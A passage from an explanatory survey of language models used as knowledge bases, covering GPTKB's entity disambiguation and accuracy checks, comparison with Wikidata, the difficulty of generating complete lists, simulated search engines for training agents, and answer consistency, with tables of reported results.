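The software behind v1.5 identified entities by name alone, so Munich the city and *Munich* the 2005 film shared one entry, while a person with two names had two. These mix-ups spread because the model then states facts about whichever namesake is more prominent. For example, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* that the Eurozone, which has 21 members, had 365 when they identified entities by name and 30 with their new method.

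GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity an identifier and a short description. GPT-5.1 generates the facts and descriptions, while the cheaper GPT-5-mini recognises entities and tells them apart. Suppose GPT-5.1 produces the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich). Software retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar names, and GPT-5-mini compares their descriptions with the triple. If the only Munich so far is the capital of Bavaria, the film becomes a new entity with its own description. A second check compares that description with those of other entities with the same name. This helps with names such as "Faculty of Law", which 309 entities share. Later prompts for facts about the film include its description.

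Hu and colleagues checked these decisions by hand, 100 of each kind. When the system merged two mentions, it was right 98% of the time if the names were the same and 91% if they differed. In one mistake, it merged an Eleonora Gonzaga who died in 1550 with a Holy Roman Empress of the same name who lived a century later. It was right every time it kept apart two entities with the same name. Smaller models do this less well. In tests of *GPTKB Studio*, which lets users build such knowledge bases with models of their choice, 78% of merges were correct.

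*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that its full run took 70 days, cost $6,992 and produced 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. One of the researchers checked 200 triples against the web and found 94.5% true and 2% false. A second researcher rechecked half of them and rated 90% true. In an automatic check of 1,000 triples, a model that could search the web rated 92.8% true, but only 80.0% when it was given the triples without descriptions of their subjects.

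### Where the gain came from

On the human checks, the share of true triples rose by about 19 points from v1.5 to 2.0. In the meantime, the researchers had changed the model, the way of identifying entities and the way of checking triples. Separating these effects would require running both models through both systems and using one judge throughout, which none of these papers does. But the checks they did run allow a rough comparison:

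| Version | Judge | Saw description? | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.5 | Llama 3.1 70B, fixed search | No | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| v1.5 | Human | No | 75% | 14% |
| 2.0 | Llama 4 Scout, fixed search | No | 79.9% | 19.9% |
| 2.0 | Model that searches the web | No | 80.0% | 7.7% |
| 2.0 | Model that searches the web | Yes | 92.8% | 0.5% |
| 2.0 | Human | Yes | 94.5% | 2.0% |

The check by Llama 4 Scout is the closest match to the automatic check of v1.5, because both used a fixed search query for each triple. Between these two checks, the share of triples rated true rose by only about four points and the share rated false did not fall. Hu and colleagues also tried two judges that wrote their own search queries, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rated 76% and 84% of triples true but fewer than 2% false, and labelled most of the rest plausible. Judges limited to a fixed search therefore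 seem to call many triples false when they have only failed to find support for them. For the same reason, the estimate that one in five of v1.5's triples is false is probably too high.

Showing the judge a description raised the share of triples judged true by about 13 points. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain may be bias, because a language model wrote both the description and the triple. But the description also identifies which John Martin a triple is about, which is necessary for checking it. To that extent the gain is legitimate, because the description makes records easier to verify, even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

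Disambiguation can also prevent errors. In v1.5, 18 of the 50 unverifiable triples had a doubtful subject or relation. If a quarter of all triples were not true, such cases made up about 9% of all triples. Better disambiguation could have fixed some of them, along with any wrong objects that came from confusing two entities with the same name.

In a trial before their main run, Hu and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-5.1's triples by hand without descriptions and found 83.5% true. The hand check of v1.5 had found 75%, but with samples this small the difference could be chance. An earlier change of model made a much larger difference. The first GPTKB used GPT-4o-mini, and a check much like the one on v1.5 rated only 31% of its triples true and 61% plausible. The larger GPT-4o reached 78% in a smaller run at the time, so the big improvement came from moving to a full-sized model. Later generations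 seem to have improved mainly in how many facts they supply. Giordano and Razniewski tested nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, and found accuracy between 75% and 88%. The share of the sources' facts that the models supplied varied much more and was generally higher in the newest ones.

The model and the disambiguation together probably made the facts themselves four to nine points more accurate. The rest of the 19-point rise most likely comes from checking the facts with descriptions and better searches.

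### Compared with Wikidata

Wikidata, which volunteers write and maintain, is much larger than either version of GPTKB:

| | Wikidata | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | over 110 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Triples | 1.62 billion | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Share of entities also in Wikidata | – | 43% | 63% |
| Women recorded per man | about 0.2 | 1.16 | about 0.5 |

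About 2.6 million of GPTKB v1.5's entities are also in Wikidata, which is only around 3% of the 77 million Wikidata entities that are not scholarly articles. GPTKB v1.5 therefore could not replace Wikidata even if every triple were true. However, in a sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8% were not in Wikidata, and the researchers could verify 90.5% of those on the web. Most of them occur only once in the knowledge base. Generated records could therefore be a source of additions to Wikidata, provided that someone checks them first.

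The two sources also differ in subject matter. Scholarly articles make up 38% of Wikidata, followed by people at 10% and astronomical objects at 7%. In v1.5, people are the largest group, at 19%, and films, companies, books and songs are also common. Its triples often describe achievements, and 1.5 million of them list a "notable work".

GPTKB v1.5 is heavily skewed towards the United States. Americans account for 31.5% of its nationalities but 4.3% of the world's population, whereas Indians account for 3.6% and 18.2%. Nearly a third of its cities are in the United States. This may be because the prompts were in English, as was probably most of GPT-4.1's training text. The gender balance is less predictable. Wikidata records about one woman for every five men, but v1.5 records slightly more women than men, which Ghosh and colleagues take as a sign that OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 to counter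 gender bias. However, v1.5 gives a gender for only 22% of people, and in GPTKB 2.0 men outnumber women two to one. Counts from a generated knowledge base are therefore a poor guide to the real world, even when the individual records are accurate.

A materialized knowledge base also has little information about events after its model's training cut-off. OpenAI gives June 2024 as the cut-off for GPT-4.1, and few of the 2024 deaths in GPTKB v1.5 are dated to that month or later. Volunteers can add a new death to Wikidata the same day. Updating GPTKB 2.0 would require another run with a newer model, or extra software to find and replace outdated triples.

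### What "not found on the web" can show

All these checks depend on what a search finds. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) provide the clearest data on claims that a search cannot settle. In *LLMpedia*, they had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles by the same layer-by-layer method. To check a random sample of 1,000 articles, they split articles into claims, and a judge marked each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the evidence. Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects in the sample. It supported 68.4% of the claims about those subjects, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled.

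The share of true claims could therefore be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, depending on how many of the open claims are true. Saeed and Razniewski also report a precision of 97.1%, which excludes the open claims. Most of the uncertainty concerns obscure subjects. The share of open claims rose from 4% at one step from the seed to 43% at six steps, while the share of refuted claims stayed at 2% or less.

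The data don't establish Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model does not make more false claims as subjects become more obscure. A false claim about a famous person is easy to refute because many pages give the right answer, but hardly any page will contradict an invented detail about a minor official. The refuted share could therefore stay low even if many of the open claims were false. In *LLMPEDIA*, a later description of the encyclopedia, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) more cautiously say that the open claims may be either obscure knowledge or plausible hallucinations.

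The researchers also give an example of how much the results depend on which sources are checked. GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics yielded ten claims. Wikipedia supported four and left six unresolved, but the researchers found support for five of those six on other reputable websites. Treating "not found" as "false" applies the closed-world assumption to the web, or even to a single website.

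Judges can also fail to confirm correct facts, even when supporting evidence is available. When Giordano and Razniewski gave their judge facts taken from Wikipedia, with the same Wikipedia articles available as evidence, it confirmed only 91.5%. A model also correctly placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, a locality of Kolkata, but the judge did not confirm the claim because the passages mentioned only Kolkata. A judge can also confirm a false claim, because a search for a name can return pages about someone else who shares it.

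If a search doesn't find a record, users can't easily check it, which may be reason enough not to rely on it. But to find out whether a model is inventing records, researchers need to ask about subjects they already know to be real or made up. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 entities, including a "Valdora Strait", and asked models for facts about them, telling the models as usual that they could return an empty list. GPT-5.4 returned triples for 22 of the entities, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

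## Can a model return a complete list that meets given conditions?

A database query usually returns every row that meets some conditions, such as all of Kurosawa's films from the 1950s that run longer than two hours. A model may have learned every fact involved and still get the list wrong, because it must include every match and nothing else. After each item, it either adds another or ends the list, so it can stop too early and omit matches, or continue too long and add false entries. The probability of stopping depends on the prompt and the items already written, but nothing checks whether any matches are still missing.

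### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that 20 films meet the conditions and a model returns 15 titles, 12 of them correct. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, here 12/15 or 80%. Recall is the share of true members that the model returned, here 12/20 or 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{\text{returned} + \text{true}} = \frac{2 \times 12}{15 + 20} \approx 0.69.$$

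A model can't get a high F1 by listing as many titles as it can. If it returned 200 titles that included all 20 films, recall would be 100%, but precision would be 10% and F1 only 0.18.

The list of 15 titles fails the stricter test in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which counts an answer as complete only if it contains every verified item and nothing false.

### Running SQL over a model's memory

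Database researchers have tried to get better lists by breaking each query into small steps. Saeed, De Cao and Papotti (2023), in *Querying Large Language Models with SQL*, built a prototype called Galois, which accepts ordinary SQL but uses a language model as the store. For the Kurosawa query, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Galois asks the model for the keys, in this case film titles, and repeats "Return more results" until no new ones arrive.
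2. For each title, it fills in a template to ask whether a condition holds, such as whether the film runs longer than 120 minutes.
3. If a later step needs another column, such as the year, it asks for that value for each title.
4. Ordinary code puts the values into a standard format and carries out any joins, counts and averages.

Errors compound across these steps. Suppose the model lists 80% of the films that belong in the answer, filters 90% of those correctly and gives the right year for 90% of the films it filtered correctly. If the errors are independent, $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or 65%, of the films that belong end up in the answer with the right year. Joining each film to a table of directors also requires the director's row. If the model lists that row 80% of the time and fills it in correctly 90% of the time, the share falls to 47%. In practice the errors aren't independent,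 because a model tends to do well on a famous film at every step and badly on an obscure one.

The original results, from GPT-3.5 Turbo, now belong to history. On 46 queries about general topics such as geography and airports, these shares of the values matched a real database:

| Method | All queries | Filters only | Counts and averages | Joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galois | 50% | 80% | 29% | 0% |
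| Plain question | 44% | 71% | 20% | 8% |

The joins failed because the model wrote the same thing in different ways, such as "IT" for Italy in one table and "ITA" in the other. With GPT-3, a query took about 110 prompts on average.

*Logical and Physical Optimizations for SQL Query Execution over Large Language Models* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of Galois that chooses which conditions to put in the first prompt. Requesting all films and filtering afterwards requires a very long list, but a prompt with several conditions can make the model leave out rows that qualify. Galois therefore first prompts the model to identify the conditions it can handle with high confidence. It also chooses between requesting whole rows at once and requesting the keys first. To do this, it prompts the model for its confidence in finding the keys and raises that number to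 the power of the number of columns. With Llama 3.1 70B, it requests keys first if the result is above 0.6. At a confidence of 0.9, it would request keys first for four columns (0.66) but not for five (0.59).

The new version gave better answers than the original on 77 queries, using less than a tenth of the tokens:

| Method, with Llama 3.1 70B | F1 on single values | Expected rows returned correctly | Tokens used |
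|---|---|---|---|
| Question in words | 0.24 | 6.5% | 0.83 million |
| SQL given straight to the model | 0.43 | 35.1% | 0.33 million |
| Original Galois | 0.52 | 38.9% | 19.71 million |
| New Galois | 0.56 | 46.4% | 1.72 million |

Even the best method returned fewer than half of the rows correctly, although the scoring accepted numbers within 10% of the true value. Results also depended heavily on the subject. The same 13 queries averaged 0.86 across three quality measures for presidents of the United States and 0.48 for presidents of Venezuela. Repeatedly asking for more rows soon stopped helping. For the five queries that reached the limit of ten rounds, raising the limit to 20 improved scores by only 0.06% and used 24% more tokens.

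*RelationalFactQA* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025), a larger test later built by several of the same researchers, had nine models write tables from memory in answer to 696 queries. The correct answers averaged 27 rows and five columns. GPT-4.1 did best, but it returned just 24.7% of the expected rows correctly. Its F1 on single values was much higher, at 0.65, so many of the right values were in rows that contained errors. Its combined score was 0.85 on the ten queries without conditions and 0.39 on those with a numerical condition.

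Models make some of these errors when writing a table even though they know the correct values. In a table of US counties, one model gave the area of Maricopa County as 8,500 square miles, but it gave the correct 9,224 when asked about that county alone. The benchmark's scoring would accept 8,500 because it allows a 10% error. As the number of requested columns rose from one to fifty, accuracy on a single column, such as the state, fell from 100% to 20%.

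### Covering a whole closed set

Testing whether a list is complete requires a set whose members are not in dispute, such as the 88 constellations recognized by the International Astronomical Union. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,183 questions that each ask for such a set. The answers come from textbooks, official websites, government documents and similar sources in ten fields, and the collection excludes disputed or fast-changing topics. The sets have between 5 and 161 members, with a median of 12.

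They also wrote 4,800 multiple-choice questions that require a model to filter, count or compare the members of these sets without being told to list them. Random guessing would get 10% to 12.5% of these right. The researchers tested 11 open models in English, including these six:

| Model | F1 on lists (out of 100) | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.9 | 35.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.3 | 19.9% |
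| Gemma 3 27B | 27.3 | 32.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.5 | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 12.2 | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 5.3 | 24.4% |

These scores are low for sets that are mostly short and well documented. But the list scores probably measure more than knowledge. Qwen3.5 27B had the highest multiple-choice accuracy of any model, yet it did worse on lists than Gemma 3 4B, which is about a seventh of its size. Some of the difference may come from how a model responds to a request for a list. Across individual questions, listing a set well had almost no correlation with answering questions about it.

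A complete list is not enough for a model to count or compare correctly. Giving models the complete set raised their average multiple-choice accuracy only from 31.9% to 33.9%. Accuracy rose to 46.8% when they also had to reason step by step. The closed model Gemini 3 Flash reached 65.2% with step-by-step reasoning but without being given the set. The researchers read 100 of its errors and attributed 42 to incomplete knowledge of the set, 38 to mistakes in using it and 17 to not recognizing what the question required. They did not report list scores for closed models.

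### Judging is easier than listing

A model that leaves out a constellation may not know it, or may know it but fail to list it. To separate these cases, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, used tasks that need almost no knowledge. They showed a model 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked it to list every word that fits. Then they asked separately whether each word fits. They did the same with lists of integers and rules such as "is prime". A program computed the correct answers, so the answer key was complete.

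| Model | Words: listing F1 | Words: judging F1 | Integers: listing F1 | Integers: judging F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The gap between judging and listing was 0.25 to 0.34 for words and 0.21 to 0.30 for integers. The integer results are the clearest evidence that listing is difficult in its own right, because the 7B and 72B models judged every number correctly and still produced faulty lists. Part of the gap comes from copying errors. In a follow-up test, 42% of the words that the 3B model listed were not among the 15 it had been shown, compared with 1% for the 14B model. Replacing the free list with a form with a box for every word raised the 14B model's F1 from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below its 0.76 for judging.

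The models could also state the rules almost perfectly. When Chen and colleagues asked for a short Python function that tests a word and ran it on the 15 words, the three smaller models scored between 0.98 and 1.00. So when a computable rule defines the set, it is better to ask for the code than for the list.

In stronger models, reasoning nearly closes this gap between listing words and judging them. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 for listing and 0.93 for judging, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 and 0.96. With reasoning, the gap shrank to 0.01 for GPT-5.1 and 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8, probably because the models could check each word before writing the list.

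But most database queries don't come with a list of candidates, and no short function can work out who directed a film. Another of the paper's tasks, listing every word with a given meaning, is closer to a database query. Four Qwen2.5 models and a Gemma model scored 0.15 to 0.25 for listing the words and 0.33 to 0.79 for judging whether a given word had the meaning. The true gaps are probably smaller, because the reference dictionary, WordNet, lacks some real synonyms, so some correct answers count as wrong. Judging is also easier because the question supplies the word, just as multiple-choice options helped models with reversed facts in Calderon and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues did not test whether reasoning helps with synonyms.

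### Why missing entries are harder to notice

A user can look up a false entry, but to notice an omission they have to think of the missing item themselves, which is the task they gave the model. Even someone who could correctly judge whether any item meets the conditions could not confirm that a list is complete without knowing all the candidates or how many items should be on it. Knowing the total helps only partly, since a user who knows there are 88 constellations can tell that a list of 87 is one short, but not which one is missing.

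Chen and colleagues tested this by asking models to correct lists of synonyms. They added two wrong words to some lists and removed two right ones from others. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B removed 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The 72B model restored 38%, but also added an average of more than five unsupported words to each list that was already correct. GPT-5.1 had a similar problem when it reviewed the lists of 15 words, even though it was given all the candidates. If we subtract the changes it made to correct lists, it was clearly better than chance at finding false entries, but not at finding omissions.

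Omissions and false entries also affect counts and averages, and someone who sees only the final number can't tell which errors went into it. The list of 15 films has eight omissions and three false entries, so its count is only five too low. With eight false entries, the count would be exactly right, although 40% of the titles would be wrong. Averages can shift because the missing items are seldom a random sample. If the 12 correct films average 150 minutes, the eight missing ones 130 and the three false ones 160, the true average is 142 minutes, but the list gives 152.

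### Asking item by item

Although models judge items better than they list them, having a model check its own combined lists did not reliably improve the results. Chen and colleagues sampled ten lists per question at a temperature of 0.9, combined them and asked the same model about every item. F1 fell for three of the four Qwen2.5 models and rose only from 0.19 to 0.21 for the fourth. (The paper labels these as results for the lists of 15 words, but the scores fit only the synonym task.) The ten lists together contained at most 55% of the true members, and checking cannot add the missing ones. The models were also poor at judging their own suggestions, many of which were near misses and harder to reject than the wrong words in the earlier test.

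Checking each item works much better when the candidates come from elsewhere. In the integer test, Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.79 when it wrote the list and 1.00 when it judged the numbers separately. This method needs one prompt per candidate, so checking a catalogue of 10,000 films against a single condition would take 10,000 prompts. The original Galois also uses many small prompts, but the model has to supply the candidates too. It used about 60 times as many tokens as giving the SQL straight to the model, and F1 on single values rose only from 0.43 to 0.52.

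## When can a prompted model stand in for a search engine?

Models are better at judging candidates than at listing them, so it helps to get the candidates from another source. For most questions that source is a search engine, which matches a query against an index of published pages and returns links with short extracts. In search simulation, a prompted model writes text that can look just like these results, but the results need not come from real web pages. The prompt gives the query and any conditions, such as the number of results and whether they should be useful or noisy.

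Researchers have mostly simulated search to train search agents, which are models that answer questions by writing queries, reading the results and searching again if necessary. These agents learn by trial and error, and training one can take hundreds of thousands of searches. Three projects from 2025 and 2026 replaced the search engine in this training with a language model.

### Generating results or generating identifiers

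Search simulation differs from generative retrieval, which *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as generating the identifiers of documents. Each identifier belongs to one document in a fixed collection. The model turns a query into an identifier without looking it up, and software can then fetch the document. The model may pick the wrong document, but the user still reads a text from the collection. If the identifier matches nothing, there is no text to show.

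Generative retrieval replaces only a search engine's index, while search simulation also replaces the documents. A simulated result may include a web address that doesn't work.

### ZeroSearch

*ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on a simulated search engine to avoid the fees and unpredictable result quality of a real one. The simulator's prompt begins "You are the Google search engine" and asks for five documents of about 30 words each. One word in the prompt, "useful" or "noisy", sets the documents' quality. The prompt also includes the question the agent is trying to answer and the correct answer.

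Without further training, a model's simulated results differ noticeably in style from real ones. The researchers therefore tuned their simulators on real results:

1. A model answered questions with the help of a real search engine, and the researchers kept each query with the documents it returned.
2. A model acting as judge labelled a document useful if it contained enough information to answer the query, and noisy if it did not.
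3. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to write either kind of document on request.

While the agent trained, the simulator gradually produced more noisy results. When a share $t$ of the training was complete, the probability of noisy results was

$$P(t) = P_{\text{start}} + (P_{\text{end}} - P_{\text{start}}) \times \frac{4^{t} - 1}{3},$$

where $P_{\text{start}}$ and $P_{\text{end}}$ are the probabilities at the start and the end. For agents with 7 billion parameters, the probability rose from 0 to 0.75. Halfway through, $4^{0.5}$ is 2, so the fraction is 1/3 and the probability was only 0.25. The agent could learn how to search with mostly good results and met most of the noise later. A real search engine offers no such control.

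All the agents used the real Google when Sun and colleagues tested them. The table gives the average share of correct answers on seven sets of questions for an agent with 3 billion parameters:

| Source of search results during training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.8% |
| 14B simulator, prompted but not tuned | 31.5% |
| 3B simulator, tuned | 30.5% |
| 7B simulator, tuned | 33.5% |
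| 14B simulator, tuned | 34.5% |
| Google | 32.8% |

The tuned 14B simulator beat Google by 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. But Sun and colleagues made the same comparison for six agents, and the version trained on simulated results was ahead every time, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. They also estimated that about 64,000 searches would cost $587 in fees for Google results, compared with $71 for the hardware to run the 14B simulator.

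Fan and colleagues later got more mixed results with the larger Llama 3.1 8B. They compared ZeroSearch with training on real searches of Wikipedia, again using Google for the tests. ZeroSearch did better when training started from the version of Llama tuned to follow instructions (41.5% against 37.1%), but much worse when it started from the base version (27.9% against 40.4%). Simulated search can evidently be good enough for training small agents, but it does not reliably beat real search.

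The simulated documents could still contain errors. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the agent needed to know who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, and the prompt supplied the answer, Tom Dumoulin. The simulator wrote a "useful" document that correctly placed Dumoulin second but put Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third. Another useful document correctly named *The Angel of Darkness* as the sequel to Caleb Carr's novel *The Alienist*, but dated it to 1994, the year of the first book. Both documents repeated the fact from the prompt correctly but got details around it wrong. Someone using such a simulator to look something up would have no answer to put in the prompt.

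### A model that searches its own memory

Fan and colleagues used a single model, without a separate simulator, in a method they call self-search. The model writes its reasoning, a query, the search results and the answer as one continuous text, with markers around each part. All of it comes from the model's parametric knowledge, so self-search is closed-book answering in the form of a search.

To see how much a model could answer in this way, they sampled up to 1,024 attempts at each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct:

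$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{K-C_i}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $K$ is the number of attempts sampled for each, and $C_i$ is the number of correct attempts at question $i$. The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $K$ are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20%, but pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or 78%.

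On Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require combining several facts, Llama 3.1 8B reached 87.2% with 1,024 attempts, up from about 35% with one. On TriviaQA it reached 81.2%, almost the same as the 81.4% of a model with 70 billion parameters.

These scores are a poor measure of how useful the model would be, because a question counts as solved even if 1,023 of the 1,024 attempts are wrong. Some correct answers will be lucky guesses. For example, one question in the paper is who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded. A model that named presidents at random would almost certainly give the correct answer, James Madison, at least once in 1,024 attempts. Random guessing would usually get a yes-or-no question right within a few attempts.

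A user who wants one answer has to choose among the attempts. The simplest way is to take the most common answer, but Fan and colleagues found that adding votes improved accuracy only slightly. Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose a model gives Conti's birthplace as Rome in 30% of attempts and as Florence, the correct answer, in 20%, with the rest spread over other cities. After 20 attempts, there is a 99% chance that Florence has come up at least once, but collecting more votes makes Rome more likely to win. To pick out Florence, the user would have to know the answer already or look it up.

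Training improved the answers that models gave on a single attempt. In self-search reinforcement learning (SSRL), the model earns a reward for a correct final answer and a small extra reward for following the required format. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on six sets of questions from 25.0% to 43.1%, slightly above the 41.5% of the best agent that could use Google. The training may have helped the model recall facts it already stored, as reasoning did in Calderon and colleagues' tests.

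The result didn't hold for other models or harder questions. With Qwen 2.5 7B, SSRL scored 30.2%, compared with 37.7% for an agent that used Google. On 200 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, four SSRL-trained models got 2.7% to 7.0% right from memory. When the researchers replaced the self-written search results with real ones, the same models got 35% to 51% right.

Self-search also can't find anything that happened after training. One model, asked when Philadelphia last won the Super Bowl, answered 2017. That matched the answer key, but the Eagles had won again in February 2025.

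The scores cover only final answers, not the search results the model writes along the way. Fan and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. In one attempt, it wrote results that included a 2015 film by Andrzej Munk, who died in 1961, and then named Munk's mother. In another, its results listed Andrzej Wajda as the director, and it gave a different name for the mother. The correct answer was Małgorzata Braunek.

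A model can answer correctly even after writing false search results. An SSRL-trained Llama model correctly answered that *Dictyosperma* and *Huernia* are both genera, after writing a result that placed *Dictyosperma*, a palm, in the asparagus family. In another case, the same model wrote a second set of results to check who plays the mouse in *Alice in Wonderland*. These repeated its first answer and attributed it to Wikipedia and IMDb, although the model had consulted neither.

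### How closely simulated results match real ones

The best measurements of how well a prompted model can stand in for a search engine come from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, June 2026). The team trained two models to predict what an agent will see after each action, whether the agent is searching the web, typing commands or clicking through a phone app. They also built a benchmark of 2,170 cases from real sessions. In each case, a model receives the session so far and the agent's next action, and predicts the response. GPT-5.2 then compares the prediction with the real response and scores it for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality (being complete without being too long). The model's score is the average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

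Search was the hardest of the seven domains for every one of the 16 models tested:

| Domain | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 70.20 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Tool calls | 70.10 | GPT-5.4 |
| Software engineering | 68.49 | Qwen-AgentWorld 397B |
| Android phone | 61.74 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Command line | 59.18 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Web browsing | 54.66 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Search | 37.82 | Qwen-AgentWorld 397B |

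After special training, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 7 points higher on search than the model it was built from, but barely higher than GPT-5.4, which scored 37.26 without such training. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difficulty of simulating search to the web's constantly changing content and the need to keep facts consistent over many searches.

Some of the gap between domains probably comes from the scoring rules. On the command line, if the session determines the response, as with the result of a calculation, the response must match exactly. If the model cannot know the real value, such as the version number of a program that was already installed, the judge accepts any plausible one. In search, the response must match any facts and sources that appear in the real results. This rule is stricter, but it suits search because people looking up a fact need the real one, while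 a plausible version number is good enough for command-line practice.

Zuo and colleagues had three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score the responses on five qualities. Across all domains combined, all three judges scored format and consistency highest, followed by realism, then quality, then factuality. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's factuality from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5, the largest relative gain of the five qualities, but factuality still had the lowest score.

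Readers can judge the format and consistency of simulated results just by looking at them, but they have to look things up to judge factuality, which is where the results are weakest. For instance, when the smaller model was partway through training, it answered a query about the film *Big Eyes* with a result whose IMDb address had the usual form, but the number identifying the film was made up.

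### Searching an invented world

Zuo and colleagues also used their simulator to train search agents, but with about 1,000 fictional worlds in place of the real web. Each world was based on a database of 300 to 500 rows. Software based each database's design on real documents, and a language model filled it with invented facts that were consistent with one another. One world has a 2029 smartphone ranking with real brands but invented phones. SQL queries on the database produced the correct answers, and a model then wrote matching questions. Automatic checks confirmed that a search of the real web would not turn up the invented facts.

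During training, the simulator acted as the search engine of the fictional world. It was instructed to put only part of the relevant information in the extracts, so that the agent had to open pages, rephrase its queries and combine what it found.

The researchers give two reasons for inventing worlds. The agent can't skip the search and answer from memory, because the answers exist only in the fictional world. Also, a simulator that imitated a real search engine might add plausible but made-up facts, which the agent could later treat as true. Made-up facts about a fictional place can't be confused with facts about a real one, though some confusion is still possible if the fictional world contains real smartphone brands.

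ZeroSearch imitated the real web, including its errors about the Tour de France. However, Sun and colleagues left the simulated documents out of the loss to keep training stable, so the agent never learned to reproduce their text. This should reduce the risk of agents picking up false facts, but neither team measured whether theirs had.

Zuo and colleagues tested the agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that require collecting tables of facts from the real web. For an agent with 35 billion parameters, training in the fictional worlds raised F1 on single items from 34.0% to 50.3%. Training the same agent with a live search engine instead raised it to 45.6%. An agent with 397 billion parameters improved from 70.1% to 74.0% after training in the fictional worlds.

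The comparison with live search covers only the first 60 steps of training, and it doesn't show that simulated results are inherently better. The agent trained in the fictional worlds went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, because the extracts left out the full answers. With the live engine, the extracts often gave enough information, and the number of pages opened fell to 1.5. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the incomplete extracts. Shortening the extracts from a real search engine might have had the same effect, but the researchers did not test this.

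### Which uses need true results

In all three projects, the correct answers came from outside the simulator. ZeroSearch and SSRL rewarded agents for matching an existing answer key, and the fictional worlds took their answers from a database. A person who uses a model in place of a search engine has neither, and has to rely on whatever the model writes.

Realistic behaviour is enough when someone uses the results for practice and then discards them. An agent can learn to rephrase a query, open a page or ignore irrelevant results even if every fact it reads is false, as long as its reward depends on the right answer. The same should apply to testing software that displays search results, or to rehearsing rare problems such as an incomplete results page. A simulator can be better than a real engine here because the user can choose the conditions.

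Search results must be true when someone will believe them or pass them on, as when answering a question, finding a source or filling in a table. Fan and colleagues tried a compromise in which the agent always used a real search engine for its first query. After that, it used one only if the probabilities of the words in its query suggested that it was unsure. This cut the number of real searches by 20% to 42%. Compared with using real search throughout, the average score changed by between −3.4 and +1.5 points, depending on the model. But the agent still generates some of the results it reads, so this method suits tasks where an occasional false fact does little harm.

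A simulated search engine is least suitable for finding out whether something exists. A real search engine can return no results, but the ZeroSearch prompt specifies five documents for every query, so a model that follows it will write five documents about a film that doesn't exist.

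## Does a model give the same answer when asked again?

A language model, unlike a database, may give a different answer when a user doubts a generated record and asks for it again.

Consistency means agreement among a model's own answers, whether or not they are true. Researchers measure four kinds, which differ in what changes between one request and the next:

| What changes | Example | A measure |
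|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Requesting facts about Vannevar Bush twice | Overlap between the two lists |
| The wording | "*Seinfeld* premiered on ___" and "*Seinfeld* originally aired on ___" | Share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer |
| The setting | Einstein's birth date on its own and in an account of his life | Share of facts that are right in both settings or wrong in both |
| The fact, to one that follows from it | A's spouse and B's spouse, if A and B are married | Share of facts whose counterpart the model also gives |

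Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, helps only when the prompt and everything else stay the same. Rewording the prompt changes the probabilities the network computes, whatever the temperature. Temperature zero can even magnify a small change. BERT-large gave Rome and Florence almost equal probabilities of being Conti's birthplace, so a rewording that shifted one percentage point could change the answer from always Rome to always Florence. A longer prompt, or one that describes the user, can have the same effect. Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't make the model's answer about one spouse consistent with its answer about the other, since it generates them separately.

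### Repeating the same prompt

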